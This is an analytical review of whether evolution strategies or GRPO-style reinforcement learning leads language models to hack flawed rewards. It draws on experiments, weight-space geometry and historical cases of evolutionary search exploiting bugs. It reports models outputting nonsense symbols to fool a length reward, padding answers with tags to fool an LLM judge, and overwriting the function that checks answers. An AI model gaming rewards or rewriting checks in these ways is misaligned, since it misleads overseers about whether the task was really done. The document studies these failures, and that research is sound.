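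Suppose a certain symbol fools the reward, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each position. A group of 30 answers with 200 tokens each contains 6,000 tokens, so the chance that the symbol appears at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{6000} \approx 0.45$$

If one answer contains the symbol and earns a reward of 1 while the other 29 earn 0, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +5.4. The update then makes the symbol more probable. Once its probability has doubled, the next group has about a 70% chance of containing it.

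The ES experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A perturbed model therefore outputs the symbol only if the perturbation makes it the top choice at some position. If the current top choice has a probability of one half, it is 5,000 times as likely as the symbol, and the perturbation must reverse that order. Smaller changes in the symbol's favour don't affect the score. A perturbation that does make the symbol the top choice may do so on many questions at once, since the same weights produce all the answers. ES would then find this exploit less often than GRPO, but its score would jump more when it did.

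Exploits this short exist. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the policy had found a weakness in the model that judged its answers. Non-word symbols, or phrases that only open a line of reasoning, could fool such judges even when the judges had a reference solution for comparison.

The argument is much weaker for an exploit that takes many coordinated tokens, such as rewriting a test file. If the exploit needed 20 specific tokens and each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, random sampling would practically never produce the sequence. Gradient RL can find such an exploit only if the model already gives the steps a reasonable probability, and then a perturbed model may well take them too.

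Luck also matters less once a model has learned an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a model with seven billion weights that learned to overwrite the function that checked its answers so that it always passed. The model hacked the task in 96.3% of cases under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and in 85.0% under ordinary sampling.

Any protection from greedy decoding isn't inherent to evolution, since ES could also sample tokens. GRPO needs some randomness, because a greedy model would give 30 identical answers to a question and none would have an advantage. But developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that concentrates sampling on likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 5,000 to 1 become 25 million to 1. The chance of finding the symbol among 6,000 tokens then drops from 45% to about 0.02%, although the model also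 tries fewer unusual honest answers. Running ES with ordinary sampling would show how much of its reported resistance to hacking depends on greedy decoding.

### Exploits that survive noise

The main objection to the smoothing argument is that exploits need not be narrow. Whether a behaviour is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted, which neither the network's weights nor the reward function records. So there is no general reason for small changes to the weights to disrupt exploits more than intended behaviour.

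Noise in the weights would probably disrupt some exploits, such as producing a string of symbols that confuses one reward model. Other exploits are simpler than the intended task. A network that pads every answer, or gives the same answer to every question, may need less precise weights than one that solves the problem. Evolution strategies have also found exploits in practice, including a scoring bug in the Atari game Q*bert.

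ES can also strengthen an exploit that starts out rare. Suppose the exploit appears whenever a perturbation goes far enough in one particular direction, and one copy in 1,000 goes that far. Over 100 rounds of 30 copies, there is a 95% chance that at least one copy performs it. If that copy scores 100 and the other 29 in its round score 1, standardising changes its score to about +5.4 and each of the others to about −0.2, so it has by far the most influence on the update. With a step size of half σ, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the centre typically moves about 0.3σ in the exploit's direction. The chance that a new copy performs the exploit then rises from 0.1% to about 0.26%, and further occurrences would raise it again.

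If the exploit instead worked only in one tiny region of weight space, the centre would still take a step towards the copy that found it, but the next copies would scatter in other directions and almost certainly miss that region.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that at least one exploit is not an isolated spike. The paper uses a small grid world called boat race, in which an agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The designers want the agent to go round the track, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off a single tile.

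Huang and colleagues trained ten policies with PPO on the true objective, net clockwise progress, and all ten learned to follow the track. They then changed the weights in small steps along directions that had little effect on the proxy score, steering each policy towards behaviour as different as possible from its original behaviour. Three policies ended up stepping on and off one tile, and their net progress fell to zero although the search had preserved the proxy score.

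In these three cases, a path through weight space led from honest behaviour to the exploit without a large loss of proxy score along the way. This matters for ES because Hoy and colleagues found that it drifts far in directions that barely change the proxy score. Some of these directions may sharply change the true objective.

However, Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for different behaviour, and random drift might never find the same path. They also didn't measure how the hacked policies respond to random noise. An exploit can keep its high reward when the weights change in some directions but lose it after small changes in others, and training with large random noise would then avoid it.

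### Measuring how quickly the score falls

Researchers could test the smoothing argument directly by taking hacked and honest policies with the same proxy score, perturbing each one many times at a range of noise scales (σ), and plotting the average proxy score against σ. Smoothing favours honesty if the hacked policies' scores fall faster at the noise scales that ES uses, but not if the curves look the same. The same algorithm should produce both kinds of policy, because the humanoid experiment showed that the choice of algorithm alone changes how well a network tolerates noise.

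Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for ordinary tasks with no exploits in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They used ES to train a language model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Every 100 rounds, they perturbed the current model 300 times at each of several noise scales up to σ = 0.002 and scored every copy on the 800 training problems.

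Before training, adding noise to the weights hardly changed the average score but increased the spread. After 100 rounds, noise consistently lowered the score, and after 500 rounds the effect was stronger. On Sudoku, copies with noise at σ = 0.001, the scale used in training, then scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. For much of the run, all 30 copies in a round did worse than the unperturbed model. It kept improving anyway, because the differences between the copies' scores still showed which directions to move the weights were better.

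ES doesn't always end in a flat region. Its solutions to these tasks became more sensitive to noise as training went on, so smoothing would penalize a hacked policy only if that policy were even more sensitive.

A short calculation explains how a method that averages over noise can climb into a sharply curved region. For small σ, the smoothed score is approximately

$$f(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\,\nabla^2 f(\theta)$$

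where the trace, $\text{tr}\,\nabla^2 f$, adds up the curvature in every direction. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the second term acts as a penalty for sharpness. ES follows the slope of the whole expression, and the slope of the penalty depends on how the curvature changes from place to place. Where the curvature is constant, the penalty lowers every score equally and has no effect on the direction of the update. ES avoids a sharp region only if a flatter one lies within reach and the difference in curvature outweighs the gain in score.

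Dailey and colleagues scored the same random directions at different noise scales and found that directions that scored well at a large σ also tended to score well at a small one, although the agreement weakened as the scales moved further apart. So smoothing changed the path of training less than one might expect. Developers also can't raise σ freely to blur out an exploit, because training on Sudoku deteriorated when σ was too large. It also made much less progress when σ was well below 0.001.

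ES and GRPO may not reach separate regions of weight space either. Hoy and colleagues tested models at three points on the straight line between an ES solution and a GRPO solution, and found no significant drop in accuracy on any of their four tasks. GRPO's solution looked sharper in one respect. When they moved the original model's weights in the direction GRPO had learned, accuracy rose within a short distance and fell quickly beyond the trained model, whereas it rose much more gradually in the ES direction. These tests compared honest solutions, so the width of exploits in weight space is still unknown.

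In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement on flawed rewards. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp maximum of the proxy reward. If the true objective changes gradually between similar answers, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about some of them. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, so they tested the idea experimentally.

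One study trained a model with one billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model supplied the proxy score, and a stronger reward model stood in for the true objective. At each checkpoint, the researchers perturbed the policy's weights 32 times and recorded the largest fall in the proxy score. When this measure of sharpness decreased during training, the proxy's error on the policy's own summaries also decreased. The result supports a link between sharp regions and misleading rewards, but the experiment followed one policy over time and didn't compare hacked and honest policies with equal scores.

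Ackermann and colleagues also trained small models on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. One policy began to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags that raised the judge's score. The gradient grew larger at the same time, as one would expect if the policy was moving into a steep region.

They then added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which pushes training towards flatter regions. Without any penalty, gradient RL against the judge reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 37.5% to 1.9%. The same training raised accuracy to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

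Gradient-based training can also be made to favour flat regions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) adapts GRPO to look for weights whose neighbours also do well, and *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports less reward hacking in image generators after flattening the reward surface. If sharp exploits are the problem, evolution is therefore only one remedy. It may not be the most sensitive one, since a gradient penalty responds to the steepest direction while ES averages over random directions. An exploit that is sharp in only a few of a billion directions could produce a large gradient and still keep most of its score when averaged over ES's random perturbations.

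*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) offers a different geometric explanation, in which hacking is a drift away from the directions in which a model learns the real task. Its method keeps training on a trusted path by projecting each update onto that path. On this account, smoothness isn't enough to prevent hacking, because it doesn't keep the updates pointed at the task.

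Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method's preference for flatness could cause reward hacking if a proxy has maxima that are flat but wrong. They saw no such case in their experiments, but the boat-race policies that went from completing laps as intended to using a single tile, with no loss of score, suggest that such proxies may exist.

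## What happened when evolution and reinforcement learning were compared on language models?

Qiu and colleagues appear to have run the only published comparison in which a language model could hack the reward. They rewarded the model for short answers. Models trained using GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced nonsense, but they saw no nonsense from models trained with ES. With a slightly stronger penalty, GRPO didn't lead to hacking either, and it reached almost the same reward as the best ES setting. Three later groups compared the two methods on tasks with little opportunity for reward hacking. They found that ES changes a model's weights much more than GRPO does, but they disagree about whether this makes the model lose other skills.

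### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, and trained it to answer questions briefly. Each question came with a short reference answer, and the reward measured how close the model's answer came to it in length. An exact match in length scored 1 and a miss of 2,000 characters scored 0:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\left|\,\text{len(answer)} - \text{len(reference)}\,\right|}{2000}$$

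The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. A model asked for 3 + 5 earned the full reward for "8", and it would have earned the same for "7" or "#".

The training set had two questions. One was that sum, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reference answer to the second, "No", contradicts the question's premises, but this made no difference because only the length of the reference answer counted. For testing, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of eight other simple questions, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week.

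Both methods produced 30 answers per question in each round. ES used a noise scale σ of 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.0015, with a step size of half σ and no KL penalty. GRPO used a KL penalty weight β of zero or one of ten values between 0.01 and 1. The researchers ran every setting four times with different random seeds, for 1,000 rounds per run, and tabulated the settings whose mean reward passed 0.85.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Hacking seen |
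|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. Where GRPO sometimes hacked, the averages cover only the runs that didn't.

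In the runs where GRPO hacked the reward, its answers were short but contained meaningless symbols instead of words. ES reached a similar reward without producing such answers, even though its training had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that ES optimises the reward differently from GRPO.

Answers from the best ES setting differed from the reference length by about 162 characters on average, compared with about 178 for the best GRPO setting. The reference answers were at most five characters long, so nearly all of the difference came from answers that were too long. Most ES answers scored close to 1, which suggests that many were very short and a few long ones raised the average.

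GRPO hacked the reward only when it was optimising hard. In a separate set of runs, Qiu and colleagues varied its learning rate. At the two lowest rates, rewards stayed close to the original model's, whatever the penalty. Only the highest rate, with a penalty (β) of 0 or 0.01, brought most answers near the target length. They note that such settings often broke the model.

### How strong is the evidence on hacking?

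The result fits the hypothesis that ES leads to less reward hacking, but it comes from one model, one reward and two training questions, and several features of the design weaken the evidence.

In this experiment, a meaningless symbol could at best tie with the correct answer, because "8" already gets the maximum reward. In the Lego example, flipping the block earned more than trying to stack it. The original model can certainly add 3 and 5, and it can easily become brief by leaving out the explanation, so ES may have found the honest solution because it was closer to the starting point. The experiment doesn't show what ES would do if cheating earned more reward than honesty, which is the harder test.

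Leaving out the hacked runs also makes the rewards harder to compare. A model that answered every test question with a single symbol would miss the reference length by about two characters on average, for a reward of 0.999, which is higher than any average in the table. If the hacked runs scored close to that, GRPO's true average with weak penalties was higher than the table suggests, and those runs scored higher on the proxy than ES did. A fair comparison needs both methods to reach the same proxy score, and the published averages can't show that they did.

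The number of runs was also small. Two ES settings reached a comparable reward, and none of their eight runs showed hacking. If ES hacked in 30% of runs, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time. The two GRPO settings with stronger penalties also gave eight clean runs.

With a penalty of β = 0.0167, the next value tested after 0.01, GRPO stopped hacking and earned a higher average reward than the surviving runs with weaker penalties. It finished 0.008 behind the best ES setting, a difference far smaller than the spread between GRPO's own runs. Qiu and colleagues say the best β probably depends on the problem and takes an extensive search to find. Their results give this some support. The value after 0.0167, about 0.028, is missing from the table, presumably because its mean reward fell short of 0.85, yet the next one up passed. ES had the practical advantage of saving the researchers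 a search for the right penalty, but GRPO could also avoid this exploit.

ES was also more consistent between runs. The paper reports that GRPO's standard deviation in reward was 15.5 times that of ES, but this figure compares the most variable GRPO setting in the table with the least variable ES setting. For the best setting of each method, the ratio is a little under five.

The experiment defined hacking as producing nonsensical symbols, so a short wrong answer, such as "Lyon" for the capital of France, would not have counted. The table reports reward and KL divergence but not the share of correct answers, which would have measured the true objective directly and been easy to calculate for eight questions. The appendix lists the questions but none of the trained models' replies, so readers can't judge how clean the ES answers were.

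The comparison also doesn't separate evolution from greedy decoding, which may by itself have kept ES from finding the odd symbols.

Finally, the outcome may depend on the version of GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated another part of the original study, the Countdown arithmetic puzzles, with the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO. On Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion weights, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% accuracy for ES and at most 14.9% for any gradient method. Abdi and colleagues got 15.2% with ES, close to the original figure, but 37.6% with GRPO. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, GRPO also scored higher than ES, 56.4% to 53.0%, whereas in the original study ES had scored higher, 37.3% to 31.0%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings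 or evaluation may explain the reversal. If those details can more than double GRPO's accuracy on the same model, they could also change how often models trained with GRPO hack their reward.

The public claims are broader than the experiment. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies vs Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a blog post from the company whose laboratory led the work, lists "no observable reward hacking" among the general properties of ES. The researchers' ICML 2026 poster makes the weaker claim of "less tendency to reward hacking". The paper itself predicts that models trained with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails.

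No one appears to have published a repeat of the conciseness experiment, or any other comparison of ES and GRPO on a language model with a reward chosen because it can be exploited. The later studies trained models on puzzles, mathematics and reading questions with known answers, where a high score nearly always means that the model did the task, so they can't show which method hacks less. They do test the prediction about guardrails, which assumes that ES leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

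### Does evolution stay closer to the original model?

In the conciseness experiment, ES reached a given reward while changing the model's outputs less than GRPO did. The best ES setting had a KL divergence of 0.813, compared with 1.591 for the best GRPO setting. However, GRPO's runs varied widely and each setting had only four runs, so the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors and could plausibly be due to chance.

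A stronger KL penalty should hold a model closer to the original, but in the table GRPO's divergence rose from 0.861 without a penalty to 1.591 at β = 0.0167. The missing runs may explain the rise. If the hacked runs had moved furthest from the original model, removing them would make GRPO's divergence without a penalty look smaller than it was.

Hoy and colleagues ran a better test. They trained their four-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, first on Countdown, then on mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They gave ES 100 rounds per task and ran GRPO without a KL penalty, using three random seeds for each method. After each stage, they measured how much the model's outputs had changed on the task it had just learned and on the other three.

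On Countdown, the first task, ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did, which agrees with the conciseness result. The average divergence was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, and the ranges across seeds did not overlap. But training on Countdown changed the model's answers on the other tasks more with ES than with GRPO. The typical ES run shifted its chemistry answers by 0.137, against 0.012 for GRPO, and its BoolQ answers by 0.135, against 0.051.

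Over the whole sequence, the average drift on the other tasks was 53% of the drift on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO. The size of this difference is uncertain because the ES ratio had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across seeds, and single runs of either method could drift far more than usual. One GRPO run shifted its BoolQ answers by 4.4 while training on chemistry, compared with a typical shift of 0.04.

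Hoy and colleagues repeated the sequence once on a three-billion-weight Llama model, and the contrast largely disappeared. After training on Countdown, the divergence on that task was 0.069 for ES and 0.072 for GRPO, and GRPO had moved slightly further on chemistry and BoolQ. They conclude that ES's KL advantage isn't universal.

Only answers to the training questions earn reward, so an exploit has to appear in those answers. A small divergence on the training task therefore limits how far a model can have gone in exploiting it. Guardrails mostly concern requests that never appear in training. The Qwen results suggest that ES changes a model's behavior more than reinforcement learning does on such requests, which counts against the prediction that ES protects guardrails better.

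### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues measured an 87-fold difference in weight movement after Countdown, and the ratio ranged from 91 to 107 through the later tasks. The change under ES was also widespread. Only 2 to 4% of weights changed by at most 0.00001 under ES, compared with about 88% under GRPO.

Their random-walk law follows from the ES update. Consider a single weight that has no effect on the reward. In each round, ES adds up the random changes $\varepsilon_i$ that its $N$ copies made to this weight, multiplied by their standardised scores $Z_i$:

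$$\Delta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The scores have nothing to do with this weight, so the average change is zero. But the sum rarely comes to exactly zero. Each $\varepsilon_i$ has a variance of 1, and standardising makes the squares of the scores add up to $N$, so the variance of the change is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\cdot N = \frac{\alpha^2}{N}$$

The noise is independent across rounds, so the variances add up to $\alpha^2 T/N$ after $T$ rounds. Summing over $d$ such weights gives the law's expected squared distance, $\alpha^2 T d/N$.

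The law has no adjustable constants, and it predicts that distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the task. With the settings used on Qwen3-4B and $d$ taken as four billion, the predictions match the measurements closely:

| Stage | ES rounds so far | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Countdown | 100 | 87 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
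| After mathematics | 200 | 122 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| After chemistry | 300 | 150 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| After BoolQ | 400 | 173 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Changing the task made no visible difference to the distance travelled. The large weight matrices followed the law almost exactly. The exceptions were the tiny share of weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

A distance of 87 sounds enormous, but it is spread over four billion weights. The typical weight moved by

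$$\alpha\sqrt{T/N} = 0.00075\times\sqrt{100/30} \approx 0.0014$$

which is slightly less than the noise scale of 0.0015. After 100 rounds, in other words, the trained model was about as far from the original as each perturbed copy had been from the centre. A language model can usually absorb random noise of that size, which helps explain how its weights can move so far with so little effect on its answers.

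With a step size of half σ and 30 copies, the drift under the law would grow to one σ after 120 rounds and about 2.9σ after 1,000 rounds, the length of the conciseness runs. Qiu and colleagues compared their weight changes with a random walk and found a close match on Countdown. The 2.9σ figure may be too high, though, because the conciseness run on the seven-billion-weight model had more small changes than a random walk would produce.

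The formula also gives two ways to reduce the drift, both of which require more computation. Doubling the number of copies halves the squared distance. Halving the step size and running twice as many rounds also halves it, and should give about the same progress along the reward gradient, since that progress depends on the product of step size and rounds.

The random walk also explains why Hoy and colleagues found no barrier, or drop in accuracy, between the ES and GRPO solutions. On their account, almost all of the gap between the models lies in directions that don't affect the tasks, so moving along it changes little. This weakens Qiu and colleagues' suggestion, based on ES's low KL divergence, that ES finds a fundamentally different kind of solution. ES and GRPO may have learned much the same thing, with a lot of noise added to the ES model.

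That conclusion applies to models that learned an honest task. It would be more revealing to measure reward along the line between the weights of a GRPO model that had learned to output symbols and those of an ES model that had learned to answer briefly. A sharp drop in reward along that line would suggest that the exploit and the honest solution occupy separate regions, so a method could plausibly reach one and miss the other.

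### Does the drift make a model forget?

Moving billions of weights at random could damage skills that the training task doesn't use. Hoy and colleagues checked for this with two benchmarks that weren't used in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model gained 0.8 points. Both models still scored 77.0% after the first task, so most of the ES model's loss came later. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

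ES also reduced accuracy on tasks learned earlier in the sequence. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training on it to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, although the final figure varied widely between seeds. With GRPO it stayed near 70%. The Llama model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES but did not fall under GRPO. These runs used 100 rounds per task. When Hoy and colleagues used 300, ES scored higher on each task trained alone, but its accuracy on earlier tasks fell much more sharply when the tasks were trained in sequence.

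Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting while training on a single task. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 Countdown puzzles and followed its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling as training continued and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy remained stable.

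The random-walk law may explain why the decline continued after learning had stopped. Standardising the scores gives every round the same overall influence, even when the differences between copies are mostly due to chance, so a model with nothing left to learn drifts as fast as one that is still improving. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 rounds the weights had moved about 1,000 times as far under ES as under GRPO. They attribute the forgetting to the size of the change and the number of weights it affected.

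Ba and colleagues dispute that explanation. They trained four models, three on GSM8K, a large collection of school mathematics problems, and one on a harder mathematics set. They found that ES had moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet the models largely kept their performance on other tasks. They argue that Abdi and colleagues, who used 200 puzzles, one model and one benchmark, can't separate general forgetting from overfitting to a small training set.

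Their finding that the larger weight changes account for the gains supports this view. Resetting every weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less undid between 78% and 93% of the changes, but accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. How far the weights move is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's abilities have changed.

Ba and colleagues' evidence on retention is less decisive, because ES also learned less than GRPO in those runs. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model rose from 70.3% to 73.2% under ES and to 78.1% under GRPO. The seven-billion-weight model fell from 91.8% to 91.0% under ES. A model that has learned almost nothing from its training is also unlikely to forget much. Ba and colleagues warn that ES may preserve skills unevenly across tasks and repeated updates.

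The studies are easier to reconcile if drift becomes harmful only past a certain distance. Hoy and colleagues moved a trained model's weights in several directions and measured MMLU and IFEval scores along the way. At equal distance, the ES direction did about as much harm as a random one, and GRPO's direction did more. ES causes damage because it moves the weights so much further than GRPO does. On this view, a short run with plenty of training data can leave other skills intact, but a long run on a few examples risks damaging them.

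The conciseness experiment ran for 1,000 rounds on only two questions. It measured KL divergence only on short, simple prompts, so its ES models may have lost skills that the evaluation could not detect. A general loss of knowledge wouldn't count as reward hacking, since it earns no extra reward. But it would be a drawback of using ES to avoid hacking, and it could weaken the guardrails that Qiu and colleagues hoped ES would protect.

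### Does evolution keep a wider range of answers?

Ba and colleagues found an advantage for ES in a different respect. They sampled many answers to each question and computed Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@32 measures whether the model can find a correct answer in 32 attempts.

The table gives averages in per cent. They cover six tests of mathematics, general reasoning, science and programming for the first three models, and four mathematics tests for the last.

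| Model | Pass@1: original | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: ES | Pass@32: original | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO was more accurate on a single attempt in all four cases, and ES did better with 32 attempts. Most of the differences are small. For the first three models, GRPO scored below the original model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. It had made the models more likely to give their most common answer and less likely to give rarer answers that were sometimes right. Token choices became much less random during GRPO training, but their randomness changed little under ES.

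Part of Ba and colleagues' explanation is an inequality. Suppose two perturbed models solve a problem with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. One answer from each includes a correct one with probability $1 - 0.1\times0.9 = 0.91$. Two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time include a correct one with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. A varied population is therefore more likely to find a solution than a uniform one with the same average success rate. Developers keep only the central model, and Ba and colleagues prove that it inherits this advantage only under extra conditions, including that perturbed models with higher scores are in fact more likely to succeed.

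This variety could reduce reward hacking or increase it. When a reward is flawed, a method that narrows a model onto its highest-reward answers may eliminate the honest ones completely, while a model trained with ES might keep some of them. But the inequality holds for any kind of answer, including hacked ones, so it implies that a varied population is also more likely to find an exploit, which the update would then reinforce. Ba and colleagues used tasks with no obvious exploit, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.

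## What exploits has evolutionary search found?

Evolutionary searches have exploited video games, physics simulators, software tests and the judgement of language models, so reward hacking doesn't require backpropagation. In the best-documented case in a large network, an evolution strategy averaged more than 260,000 points in the Atari game Q\*bert by triggering a bug. Most of the older cases are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how often evolution finds exploits or whether gradient RL would find fewer. Recent searches have also found exploits, but they evolve prompts or code rather than the network's weights. On one benchmark, gradient RL exploited the same kinds of flaw as these searches did.

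### The Q\*bert bug

The Q\*bert result comes from *Back to Basics*, in which a University of Freiburg team tested canonical ES, the version that ranks 798 perturbed networks and averages the best 50. The team trained networks of about 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games from screen pixels, with three training runs per game, each taking ten hours on 400 processors. They then tested each finished network on 30 plays of its game, each beginning with a random delay of up to 30 steps.

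In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase it, and completes a level by landing on every platform. Canonical ES found two strange ways to score. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the agent kept repeating this.

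In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. For reasons the team couldn't identify, the game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed towards a million until the game reached its time limit.

The run that found this bug averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games. The network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of those games and scored low in each, so the other eight must have averaged nearly a million. The remaining two runs of canonical ES averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, and the best of three runs with OpenAI's version of ES averaged 12,775.

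*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the same behavior but says the game has a known bug that keeps the agent's jump from counting as a lost life. In the Freiburg paper, the agent does lose a life, but the enemy's death earns it enough points to gain another. If so, the game works as its programmers intended, and the agent has found a repetitive way to keep scoring within the rules. Two of the Freiburg researchers co-wrote both accounts, so the discrepancy is hard to resolve from the texts alone.

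Neither account reports whether gradient RL ever found either strategy. The blinking-platform bug was probably new. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 points, and a gradient RL agent that had used the bug would have scored much higher. They also found that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug. The suicidal jump was already known, but not necessarily from gradient RL.

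Even if gradient RL didn't find these strategies, that wouldn't show that it resists exploits better unless both methods were given the same rewards. Researchers who train Atari agents with gradient RL sometimes clip the rewards, which limits how much a single event can earn. The Freiburg team left them unclipped, and noticed that their evolved agents pursued large rewards at the expense of a game's main aim. In Space Invaders, a mother ship occasionally crosses the top of the screen, and the best agent hit it every time. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appear, although it couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out.

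Neither removing random choices of action nor averaging over perturbed weights, two of the arguments for ES, prevented the Q\*bert exploit. The networks always took the action they rated highest, much as the language models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments always picked the most probable token. In each round, only 50 of the 798 perturbed copies became parents. Ranking the scores limits the influence of a single lucky copy, but once about one copy in 16 performs an exploit that scores this highly, those copies can fill all 50 places. If the copies had triggered the bug as often as the finished network did, about 213 would have done so in each round.

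### Exploits by evolved networks

Stories about exploits in evolutionary search used to circulate mostly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists, received 90, and published 32, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Some involve fitness functions that didn't capture what the experimenter wanted, and others involve bugs that the search exploited. The rest describe surprising but legitimate solutions, or parallels with biology.

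Only some of the stories involve neural networks. In one that does, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how a network can learn something new without forgetting what it already knows. They evolved networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers presented each object several times and rewarded or punished the network for eating it. Each generation, they changed which objects were edible so that evolution couldn't build the answers into the network.

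The best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons, and they ignored most of their sensory input. They scored well because the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network only needed to eat every other object, using its last reward to track which came next. Presenting the objects in random order removed the exploit.

Alternating takes far fewer working parts than learning to recognise poison, so smoothing over weights would be unlikely to favour the honest solution here.

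A legitimate result in the same collection shows how strongly the size of a region in weight space can affect which solution evolution finds. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connection weights of small robots with two light sensors and two motors. They expected a well-known design that steers smoothly towards a light, but many robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided circles. The researchers found that spinning occupied an extremely large part of the space of possible weights, whereas the classic design needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. Spinning also worked better at high speed and was less affected by differences between robots, and the researchers were happy to accept it.

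Another evolved network won by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry used neuroevolution. The network's move encoding allowed very large coordinates, and evolution found that an opening move extremely far away won many games. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited. The score counted wins correctly, so the flaw was entirely in the environment.

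### Exploits by evolved bodies, programs and organisms

The other stories involve the same kind of selection on a score, but they show less about how easily noise in a network's weights disrupts an exploit. Even so, several describe exploits that closely resemble ones found in trained networks.

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as much. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air. The Lego arm's designers made nearly the same mistake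 when they rewarded the height of a block's bottom face. In both cases, turning upside down was the easiest way to raise what had been the lowest part.

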